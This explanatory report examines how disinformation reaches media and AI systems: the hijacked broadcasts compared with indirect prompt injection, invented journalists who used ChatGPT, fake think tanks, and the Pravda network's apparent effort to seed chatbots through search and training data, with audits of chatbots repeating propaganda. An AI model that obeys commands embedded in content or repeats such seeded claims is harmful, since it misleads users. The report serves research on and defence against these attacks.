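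The hackers at Ukraine 24 used the channel's own ticker so that their text would look like its news. In the Emirates, however, viewers described an on-screen notice that announced the hack before the bulletin began. Those hackers reached the service's audience but gave up much of its credibility.

### Commands inside the content

An EAS receiver takes its commands from the same audio that it passes on to the public. Bones's programme could therefore trigger other stations' equipment by playing a recording. Indirect prompt injection exploits the same weakness in language models. In both systems, someone with access only to the content may be able to issue commands.

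The internet route for alerts avoids part of this problem by delivering them separately from any station's programme, so a presenter can't set off an alert on that route by playing a clip. A language model can't separate commands from content so completely, because it has to read both the user's question and the web page to answer.

Alert codes are much easier to check than language. They form a small, fixed set, with a defined place for the event, the location and the time, so an engineer can list every valid command and write a rule for each. Strict time is one such rule, and a technician can switch it on. English has no comparable list, so a model has to judge from context whether a sentence telling the reader to delete a file is an attack, a quotation or part of a legitimate manual.

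An AI model's ability to judge what it reads is also an advantage. A capable model would probably question a report that the dead were walking in Montana, whereas an emergency alert receiver would broadcast it if the message carried valid codes. But a deceived AI agent can do whatever its tools allow, while a receiver can only interrupt a programme and repeat the alert.

### When software listens to the broadcast

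AI systems already turn broadcasts into text. The Internet Archive records American television news and makes it searchable through captions. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, has run automatic transcription and other AI tools on television recordings. In Uganda, a United Nations laboratory built software that converted talk radio into searchable text. Commercial monitoring companies sell similar services to businesses and governments.

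A service that transcribes broadcasts would file a hijacked one under the station's name, like everything else the station airs. Speech-recognition software mainly records words, so the transcript might leave out the odd tones or abrupt change of voice that alerted listeners. A language model that later searched the transcripts would find a false statement labeled with a real station, date and time.

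The FCC's documents describe how false alerts reach listeners and other stations' receivers. They don't cover transcripts or AI systems, so they don't show whether a false broadcast has ever reached one. A monitoring company that recorded KFNC on 23 November 2025 could answer part of that question by checking its transcript of the football game. Stations must notify the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that they have sent out a false alert tone, whereas a news agency sends a kill notice to the clients who received the story.

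## Invented journalists who placed articles in real news outlets

On 22 September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, published a column about what the war with Iran was costing Americans. The author was given as Ervin B. Hoskins, a freelance writer, but OpenAI announced on 8 October that Hoskins was invented. The column got into the newspaper without any hacking, because the publisher read it, found it thoughtful and decided to run it.

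### Seven authors and nearly 100 articles

OpenAI made the announcement in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes one covert operation from Russia and another from Iran, which it called "Bogus Bylines". According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the Iranian operators invented seven authors, including Hoskins, "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison", and gave most of them American biographies. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names, published between July 2025 and October 2026.

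The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Persian and used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI blocks access from Iran. They had ChatGPT improve long English articles, adapt a draft to a particular outlet's submission rules and write the email offering it to the editor. Accounts differ on how much of the writing ChatGPT did. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes it improving articles, which suggests that the operators brought their own drafts. The Washington Post called the articles AI-generated, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI's online checker confirmed that the portrait of Hoskins in the Star came from the company's image tools.

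OpenAI could not identify who ran the operation, though it thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire. If so, the client is also unknown. The name of one persona, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign, Iran Journal reported. It is unclear whether Meta warned any editors about him.

OpenAI had banned all of the campaign's ChatGPT accounts by August 2026, but the Star ran its column in September and another outlet published an article in October. The operators may have submitted those pieces before the ban, switched to another AI tool or worked without one.

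### A dozen outlets or twenty

Press accounts disagree about how many outlets published the articles. Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران …* gives 12, and Antoniuk and Iran Journal both give roughly a dozen. All three were summarising OpenAI's report, so the report's figure is about a dozen. The Washington Post also credited OpenAI but gave "at least 20". Newsroom America's summary gives the same number as the Post, as does *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account based on the Post's reporting.

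Nobody has publicly explained why the two figures differ. OpenAI may have given the Post a later total, or the Post may have included more of the small publications that reprinted a column. Reprints alone may not explain the gap, because the report's count already included republished articles. A dozen is the safer figure for what OpenAI documented, though the true number could well be higher.

OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters could search for the bylines. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identified two of them, the progressive American site Daily Kos and the British-based Middle East Monitor. NPR also cited an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four of the false authors in Middle East Monitor, which is about a fifth of the total.

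### How the articles got in

Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, which anyone can join and where staff do not review posts before publication. The site forbids members to pretend to be someone else, but it can enforce the rule only if somebody notices. A reader who saw only the web address might easily have mistaken his posts for the news site's own journalism.

The Star's column arrived through PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had been sending articles to the newspaper for years. David Adlerstein, the Star's publisher, told the Post that he seldom ran PeaceVoice columns because his readers are mostly conservative. He ran this one because it was thought-provoking and did not attack President Trump harshly. He knew PeaceVoice, so he saw no need to check where the column came from or who had written it.

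The Star thus trusted PeaceVoice much as a larger newspaper trusts a news agency's feed. Once Hoskins got past PeaceVoice, he benefited from a relationship that other people had built over years. The column's restraint also helped him, because an editor watching for foreign propaganda might expect something shriller.

The operators did not need to know the conventions of an American opinion page, or each outlet's preferred length and tone, if ChatGPT could adjust the draft. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier.

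### What editors check

An editor who receives an article from a stranger usually looks at the writer's earlier work, reads the biography and searches for the name. If the piece reports new facts, the editor may also ask for notes, recordings or phone numbers for the people quoted. An opinion column gives the editor less to check, because its facts may come from published news and the rest is argument. Hoskins could write accurately about a real war and still deceive readers about who was writing.

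A journalist's earlier articles are weak evidence of identity. Once one outlet has published an article under an invented name, the person using that name can show it to the next editor, who may assume that the first outlet checked who wrote it. A post in an unreviewed community section can work too if the next editor doesn't look closely at where it appeared.

Larger newsrooms have made similar mistakes. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles by a supposed freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard after suspecting that AI had written them. Nobody established who was behind the name. Wired later said its editors became suspicious when the writer could not supply the details its payment system required. Jacob Furedi, an editor at the magazine Dispatch, had received a pitch from Blanchard about a secretive town in Colorado and could find no evidence that the town existed.

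Neither of those checks would necessarily have caught Hoskins. The war he wrote about was real, and publications that don't pay for opinion columns have no reason to ask for a bank account. A video call would have been a better test, though an operator could hire someone to appear on it. An editor could also have called a previous employer on a number found independently, or run the author's portrait through an image checker. These checks are a lot of work for a small weekly to do for one column.

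### No reason to withdraw

PAP's staff could recognise the false mobilisation report because none of them had written it. But Middle East Monitor's records would have shown an ordinary submission that an editor had chosen to publish. There was no sign of a break-in, such as a strange login or an article nobody remembered approving. A digital signature would not have helped, because the outlet would have signed the article in good faith.

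As a result, articles could stay up for months, whereas PAP's first false dispatch had stayed up for eight minutes. When NPR published its story on 8 October, Middle East Monitor had taken down the false authors' pages, but Hoskins's posts were still on Daily Kos. Both outlets then told the Post that they had removed the articles and were reviewing their procedures. PeaceVoice's founding director, Tom Hastings, said his organisation had tightened its existing ban on AI writing after OpenAI contacted him.

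A ban on AI writing deals with only part of the problem, because a human ghostwriter could have written the same column for the same client. It could also exclude a real freelancer who uses ChatGPT to tidy up her English. PeaceVoice and the Star needed to know who Hoskins was and who was paying him.

Quietly deleting a column also does not alert people who have already read it, because the website sends out nothing like a news agency's kill notice. An editor's note at the original address would at least reach people who followed an old link, and search engines could index the note in place of the column.

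### How far the articles reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale runs from one to six, based on how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Category Four covers material that crosses into mainstream media, Category Five covers material that a prominent person amplifies, and Category Six covers material that prompts a policy response or other concrete action.

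The Iranian articles received a four and the operation's social media comments a two. One outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the comments typically attracted a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's observation that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

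An operation that places columns directly in news outlets earns a rating close to four simply by being published, whether or not the columns persuade anyone. The evidence that the articles got into news outlets is strong, since editors accepted the authors as genuine. There is some evidence that the articles spread further, because a few outlets shared them on their own social media accounts. Follower counts are a poor guide to how many people read them, since most followers never see a given post. Nobody has measured whether readers changed their minds about the war.

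Even the operators' superiors may have overestimated the operation's success. In internal reports prepared with ChatGPT, the operators counted views of other people's posts that they had commented under, which OpenAI called misleading. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI also corrected its own earlier impact rating of a Russian operation, because the rating had relied on media partnerships that were probably fictional.

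### The false commentators of 2020

Invented commentators were being published in established outlets well before ChatGPT existed. In July 2020 Adam Rawnsley of the Daily Beast exposed a network of at least 19 false experts on the Middle East. In about a year they had placed more than 90 opinion articles in 46 publications, including the Washington Examiner, Newsmax and the South China Morning Post. The articles praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line against Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Rawnsley did not establish who had paid for the articles.

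| | Network exposed in 2020 | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | At least 19 | 7 |
| Articles found | More than 90 | Nearly 100 |
| Period | About a year | July 2025 to October 2026 |
| Outlets | 46 | About a dozen in OpenAI's report; at least 20 according to the Post |
| Who exposed it | A journalist | The company whose AI tool the operators used |

The later operation had a chatbot, but it produced about as many articles as the earlier one, over a slightly longer period and in fewer outlets. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists …* reports OpenAI's conclusion that AI let such operators work with greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability. The comparison supports the claim about fluency better than the claim about scale. It is rough, though, because investigators may have missed articles in either case and the two groups may have had very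 different budgets.

AI might not greatly increase the number of articles that invented journalists place. ChatGPT can write a hundred columns in an afternoon, but an editor still has to accept each one, and an author who offers a new column every day soon looks odd. AI probably saved the Iranian operators money and made it possible for a small team of non-native speakers to do the work. OpenAI wrote that both operations in its October report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

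AI has also made false authors harder to detect from their photographs. Raphael Badani, one of the most widely published false authors of 2020, used photographs of a San Diego businessman, which an investigator could trace to the originals. Other members of the network already had computer-generated faces, which a reverse image search would not expose. By 2026 anyone could make such a portrait with a mainstream chatbot.

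But because the Iranian operators used OpenAI's commercial chatbot, the company could see their drafts, emails to editors and internal reports, which Rawnsley had no way to obtain. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record with an AI company, so OpenAI's disclosures probably over-represent less careful operators.

OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes a different method, in which accounts probably from China used ChatGPT to write long Spanish-language news articles that news sites in Latin America then published. Some of the sites linked the named author to a Chinese company, which gave their readers at least a hint of where the articles came from.

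### False think tanks

Outside authors need an editor's approval to publish under a newspaper's name and benefit from its reputation. Operators can avoid that step by setting up an institute and calling themselves experts. Journalists quote think tanks for their specialists, statistics and quick comments, and a well-made website can make a new institute look established.

The International Burke Institute, whose website dates from February 2025, described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT users, very probably working from Russia, had been promoting the institute. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it reviewed under the names of the institute's experts were copies of work published elsewhere. One article,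 about migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

Real scholars wrote the copied work, so most of it was presumably sound. The institute published it alongside its own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia and disparaged Western countries. Someone who checked the website by reading a few of its papers could have been reassured. Contacting the supposed authors would have been a better test. The institute also claimed UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, as a partner, but UNICEF denied this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute objected to Le Monde's coverage of the OpenAI report but did not address UNICEF's denial.

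The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and replies that promoted the website, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced the articles or country reports. One report on Germany mentioned a "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light instead of the German "Ampel". OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Some people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine their connection with the operators in Russia.

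The Russian half of OpenAI's October report describes an operation the company named "Dark Clark", which used a more convincing institute. The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. The operators apparently controlled it through an invented woman, Mia Clark. They recruited people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. These recruits seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was therefore original research by real people, and an editor who phoned one of them would have heard an honest account of that work. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor, also planned to create think tanks.

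The operation that ran the centre also staged an event for newspapers to report. According to its internal reports, the operators posed as Lima's regional education authority in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that a school had held such an event. A Polish news site then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

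A reporter who called the school would have learned that the event was real. The deception was in the email that caused it, so ordinary fact-checking could confirm the story without revealing the operation. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. It also warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims of influence need outside confirmation. In the Peruvian case, the press coverage and the politician's response provide some confirmation.

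### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, targets fact-checking itself. Anonymous senders email false videos and pictures to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to check whether the material is true. Many of these carry the logos of well-known news organisations. Investigating the fakes takes up journalists' time, and publishing a debunking spreads the false claim to an audience it might not otherwise have reached.

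The Finnish company CheckFirst and the non-profit group Reset Tech reported in 2024 that the campaign had approached more than 800 organisations. In June 2025 they counted 587 separate pieces of content between September 2024 and May 2025, up from 230 in the year to June 2024, and attributed much of the increase to AI tools. One video imitated a French academic's voice to make her appear to urge Germans to riot. The researchers estimated that the campaign had sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients since September 2024, or about 700 each.

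AI does seem to have increased the volume of material in Operation Overload. Its senders don't need an editor to accept their material, so they can use everything they make. However, the number of emails measures only the senders' effort, and most recipients probably learned to ignore them. Fact-checkers have partly adapted by reporting on the campaign as a whole, which lets them warn readers without writing an article about every fake.

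### Did a chatbot cite the articles?

A chatbot that searches the web could have found Hoskins's columns on the sites of real publications, with nothing on the page to suggest a problem. Antoniuk, Iran Journal and NPR all describe the operation's reach, but none reports a chatbot citing the columns. OpenAI's August report doesn't mention a chatbot repeating the Burke Institute's index either. These sources were mostly looking at human audiences, so such cases may have gone unnoticed.

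OpenAI has the list of articles and could count how often ChatGPT retrieved them, if it still has the records. Outsiders could ask chatbots about the war and check the links they cite, but the outlets have since removed articles, so a test now would reveal little about what chatbots cited in September.

American newspapers covered the war heavily, so it was not a data void, but a chatbot would have been more likely to cite Hoskins if asked a narrow question that closely matched the argument of one of his columns. It might then have summarised his argument accurately, with its only error being to call him an American freelance writer. A test for false statements about the war would miss that error.

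Articles that stayed online for months could also have entered AI training data, since crawlers had ample time to copy them. Researchers have found that a model memorized paid press releases, but no one has reported the same for Hoskins's articles.

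## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

The Pravda network republishes pro-Russian material in bulk on websites its operators control, so they don't have to persuade an editor to accept each article, as the operators of Bogus Bylines did with each column. By November 2026, the network had published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network is separate from the older site Pravda.ru.

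Few people read these articles. Since early 2025, researchers have argued about whether the operators are publishing for AI systems and how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. One audit in March 2025 put the rate at 33 per cent, and another the following month put it at 5 per cent.

### How VIGINUM found the network

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found the network in 2023 while examining the site pravda-fr.com. Four other sites, aimed at Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking world, used the same Russian server, page code and layout. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), named after the agency's nickname for the network, links these five sites to 188 more. Of those, 41 appeared in 2022 and carried war news for Russian speakers in Ukraine. The other 147, the earliest dating from 2013, covered Russian and Ukrainian localities and ran many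 harmless stories about sport and festivals.

Software fills the sites with material copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translating the text where necessary. One translated article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023.

VIGINUM also tested how easily people could find the French site through search engines. The site did not appear among the first results for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but it ranked high in narrow searches about current events. In October 2023 it was at the top of Google's results for "leader palestine syndicate".

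The agency traced the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*. Within a few weeks of being exposed, the network had expanded significantly in the EU, according to *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), a report from EDMO, a European group of fact-checkers and researchers.

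The most widely quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation. The project counted two days of articles on ten of the network's 97 sites in January and February 2025, then scaled up. More than half of the sample came from one site, and it left out the much busier American site, so the true rate was probably higher. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave 3.6 million as the total for 2024 in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), although the sample did not cover that year. Its figure for 2025 was 6.3 million, according to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez,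 2026).

Many of the network's articles are not false. On 30 January 2025, 20 of 100 articles that the American Sunlight Project sampled from the American site were about an air crash in Washington. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has therefore picked up the network's content, but has not necessarily repeated a falsehood.

### Were the articles meant for machines?

The American Sunlight Project inferred from the sites' poor quality and tiny audience that the operators did not expect many human readers. The sites had no search box, their pictures overlapped, and scrolling often failed. The American site received 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer. The project saw no sign that the operators were trying to attract a larger audience, although Russian propagandists have spent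 heavily to reach people elsewhere.

It also pointed out that the operators had optimised the sites for search engines and had begun building the Western sites a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It concluded that the most likely audience was search engine crawlers and the programs that collect training data. It named the technique LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with content so that language models reproduce it.

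The inference is reasonable, but the evidence also fits other explanations. A contractor paid by volume, for example, might well produce ugly sites that nobody reads. The operators were building local news sites years before ChatGPT existed, and 41 of their sites were already aimed at Ukraine in 2022. Search optimisation helps a site reach people as well as machines. The audience was also not always so small. The five Western sites VIGINUM examined averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

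The project itself suggested two other motives, which could coexist with LLM grooming. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that people and other websites come across their content, and they may want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim more believable. The project also acknowledged that developers might remove duplicates from training data, which would reduce the effect of publishing many copies of an article.

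Other evidence of intent is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". People close to Russian officials were evidently discussing the idea, but Dougan is known for a different group of websites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, goes further than the American Sunlight Project and calls the network "almost certainly" intended to shape models' answers. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl.

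LLM grooming could work through training or retrieval. The American Sunlight Project worried mostly about training, but the audits mostly test chatbots that can search the web. If a chatbot links to an article from last week, it found the article by searching, so the link is not evidence about its training data.

### The audits side by side

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, using three types of prompt for each story. It asked about the story neutrally in an "innocent" prompt and as if it were true in a "leading" one. In a "malign" prompt, it tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for getting round its safeguards.

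Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the grooming theory in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, because a chatbot's answers vary. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

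*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined chatbots' citations instead of false statements. Maristany de las Casas, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about NATO, peace talks, conscription, refugees and war crimes, and recorded whether they cited sources owned by the Russian state or linked to it by researchers.

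The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, or r-FBI, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The r-FBI site is not part of the Pravda network. Euronews published the results in July 2026 in Nilsson-Julien's article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Сизов gives the number of answers as 3,000.

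In the same month, NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested chatbots on Chinese and Iranian claims as well as Russian ones (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Languages | Answers | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, each put in three ways | 10 | English in the published examples | 450 | Repeating the story, even with a caveat | 33.55% repeated it, 48.22% debunked it, 18.22% did neither |
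| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims | 4 | English | 416 | Confirming the claim; separately, citing a Pravda site | 5% confirmed it; 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on five broad topics, from neutral to malicious | 4 | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | 300 | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% cited one; two links led to Pravda |
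| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from ten r-FBI articles | 5 | English, French, German | 3,000 | Endorsing r-FBI's claims, repeating them uncritically or treating them as legitimate debate | 16.6% did so; 30.9% did not mention the source's background; 52% rejected or debunked the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories, each put neutrally and as a leading question | 6 | English | 180 | Anything short of a clear debunking | About a quarter failed |

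### Why the rates differ

Alyukov and colleagues roughly agree with NewsGuard on how often chatbots link to the network, but they disagree much more on how often chatbots repeat the false claims. NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers, or 12 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 of 416 answers, or 8 per cent. On the five questions they borrowed from NewsGuard, they found links in 14 of 160 answers, or 9 per cent.

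Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement between studies. NPR's testers asked chatbots about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point and described the supposed report. Le Point had never run the story, which came from a video with its logo. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count such an answer as a debunk, and NewsGuard's 2025 rules would class it as misinformation because it repeats the claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues would have had to decide whether the answer confirmed the claim, while ISD would have considered only its links.

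But disclaimers can't account for the whole gap between 33 and 5 per cent. In a June 2024 audit of stories from Dougan's websites, NewsGuard counted answers with disclaimers separately. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that, of 570 answers, 152 stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Leaving out those 29 would have lowered the rate only from 32 to 27 per cent.

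Alyukov and colleagues also accused NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the story as misinformation. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts is stronger, because outsiders need the prompts to repeat the test.

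The wording of the questions also affects the results. In ISD's study, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for malicious ones. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, which probably raised its overall rate. Those prompts fairly test whether a propagandist can use a chatbot to write false stories, but they are poor evidence of what an ordinary reader sees.

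Topic choice probably had the largest effect on how often Pravda links appeared. In the Harvard study, all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims had one. ISD asked about broad topics that many newspapers cover, which may be why Maristany de las Casas found only two Pravda links in 300 answers. The chatbots in his study had plenty of other Russian sources to cite, including RT and Sputnik.

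A link can also appear in an answer that rejects the claim. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a falsehood. About 20 of the others warned that the claims were unverified or connected them with disinformation, and about ten treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Treating an invented story as disputed is a milder failure than confirming it, but it still gives the story some credibility.

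Averages also hide differences between chatbots. In the Harvard study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, while Copilot provided nearly all the Pravda links. NewsGuard tested several chatbots that the Harvard study left out, but it did not publish separate results for each, so readers cannot tell whether a few weak ones raised the average.

Neither rate measures how many false answers the network caused. The network copies its stories from other sources, so a chatbot may have found the same claim on RT, Telegram or another outlet. NewsGuard's 33 per cent counts answers that repeated stories the network had spread, wherever the chatbot found them. The 56 answers that linked to Pravda are better evidence that chatbots used the network itself. Two of the ten chatbots showed no sources, so the number of answers that drew on Pravda could be higher.

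The Harvard figure has its own weakness, since all 416 answers came from 13 questions. Asking a question 32 times shows how much the answers vary, but the result still depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

### Data voids, and who fills them

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, topics with little reliable coverage, explain their results better than grooming. If someone asks a chatbot about a supposed secret laboratory in Armenia that no serious newspaper has covered, a Pravda article may be the closest match its search finds. They reasoned that successful grooming should produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions, but they found links only on narrow ones.

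On this account, a chatbot gives a false answer only when the user asks something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. The authors therefore expect ordinary users to see such answers rarely. They also considered whether the chatbots had made things up, as language models sometimes do, but they found no invented web addresses, and several chatbots supported the same false claims.

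VIGINUM's searches in 2023 fit this explanation well. The French site already ranked high for narrow searches and low for general ones, at a time when far fewer people got their news from chatbots. A chatbot that relies on a search engine would probably show the same pattern.

The main objection is that the network's purpose may be to fill data voids. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, describes these voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) as blind spots that adversaries can "create and exploit". An invented event is a data void by definition, because no honest reporter has covered it. Until a fact-checker responds, the only pages about it repeat the lie.

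Alyukov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that an operator who wanted to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, but that the network translates whatever its sources publish, including stories that Western media already cover.

Their reply would be stronger if publishing were expensive. Because software does the copying and translation, the operators can publish everything in 47 languages without knowing where the voids are, and some of it will land where nobody else has written anything. The voids explain why a chatbot's search reaches a Pravda page on one question and not on another, but the page exists because the network publishes so much. Both explanations can be true, and neither shows what the operators intended.

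The Harvard results do count against a stronger version of the grooming theory, in which the volume of Pravda content overwhelms good reporting on well-covered subjects. If it did, chatbots asked about widely debunked claims should have linked to Pravda at least a few times.

If data voids explain the problem, one remedy may be to publish reliable material on the neglected topics. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are more often wrong when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. He and other researchers also found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

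Fact-checkers may need to be careful about linking to the network's sites, because a link can help a page's search ranking even when the article containing it calls the page propaganda. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that media coverage of the network could be raising its sites' rankings this way. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also documents links from Wikipedia.

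### Sanctions and blocking

In July 2025 the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. In its announcement, *Russian hybrid threats*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) accused the company of spreading pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries. The same round of sanctions covered r-FBI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU lists 9 individuals 6 entities responsible for Russia's destabilising actions*. The sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid people in the EU to fund those listed, as Kyiv Independent's *EU slaps new sanctions on Russia over hybrid threats, disinformation* explains.

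None of these penalties takes a website offline. The network kept publishing, and CheckFirst's collection of its articles has more than doubled from 7 million. Demos found chatbots citing r-FBI a year after it was sanctioned. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU asked Google to restrict search results from sanctioned state media. However, Maristany de las Casas wrote that the European Commission still needed to clarify how sanctions apply to chatbots that cite such outlets. He also noted that ChatGPT was close to 45 million monthly EU users, the threshold for stricter duties under the Digital Services Act.

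AI companies could tell their search tools to ignore Pravda sites without waiting for regulators. NewsGuard called this a game of whack-a-mole because the operators keep adding domains, and they have changed addresses several times. But the American Sunlight Project's list shows that by early 2025 most of the sites were subdomains of news-pravda.com, so a single rule could have blocked all of those. In April 2026 the free version of Claude still cited the network's French, Finnish and Slovak sites, all under that address, so Anthropic evidently had no such rule for that product.

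NewsGuard's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that blocking Pravda would leave the original stories on RT and Telegram and copies on other sites. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article but linked to a copy on an Azerbaijani website, which a block on RT's own address would not have covered.

Maristany de las Casas recommended that companies either exclude Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. GDI suggested a regularly updated exclusion list. Labels would suit a user who wants to know what Russian media are claiming, since a chatbot that excluded those sources could not answer. Labels would help less if the chatbot stated the claim as fact in its own words.

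The companies' public responses have been less specific. Google's Gemini declined to answer some of ISD's slanted questions. After NPR shared the queries that Microsoft's search engine Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had already been updated. Such repairs may not extend to similar questions that nobody has sent in. Meta told NPR it filters its models' training data. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant. None of the statements that NPR and Euronews quoted mentioned blocking the Pravda sites.

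### Has repetition fallen?

Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories in NPR's July 2026 test, compared with 48 per cent in NewsGuard's audit sixteen months earlier. NPR's test was easier because it left out malign prompts. But the debunk rate for innocent and leading questions in NewsGuard's audit was at most 72 per cent, and surely lower, because some malign prompts would have produced debunks too. Chatbots have probably improved, though the two tests used different stories and a different set of products.

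NPR also ran its questions through ordinary search engines. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

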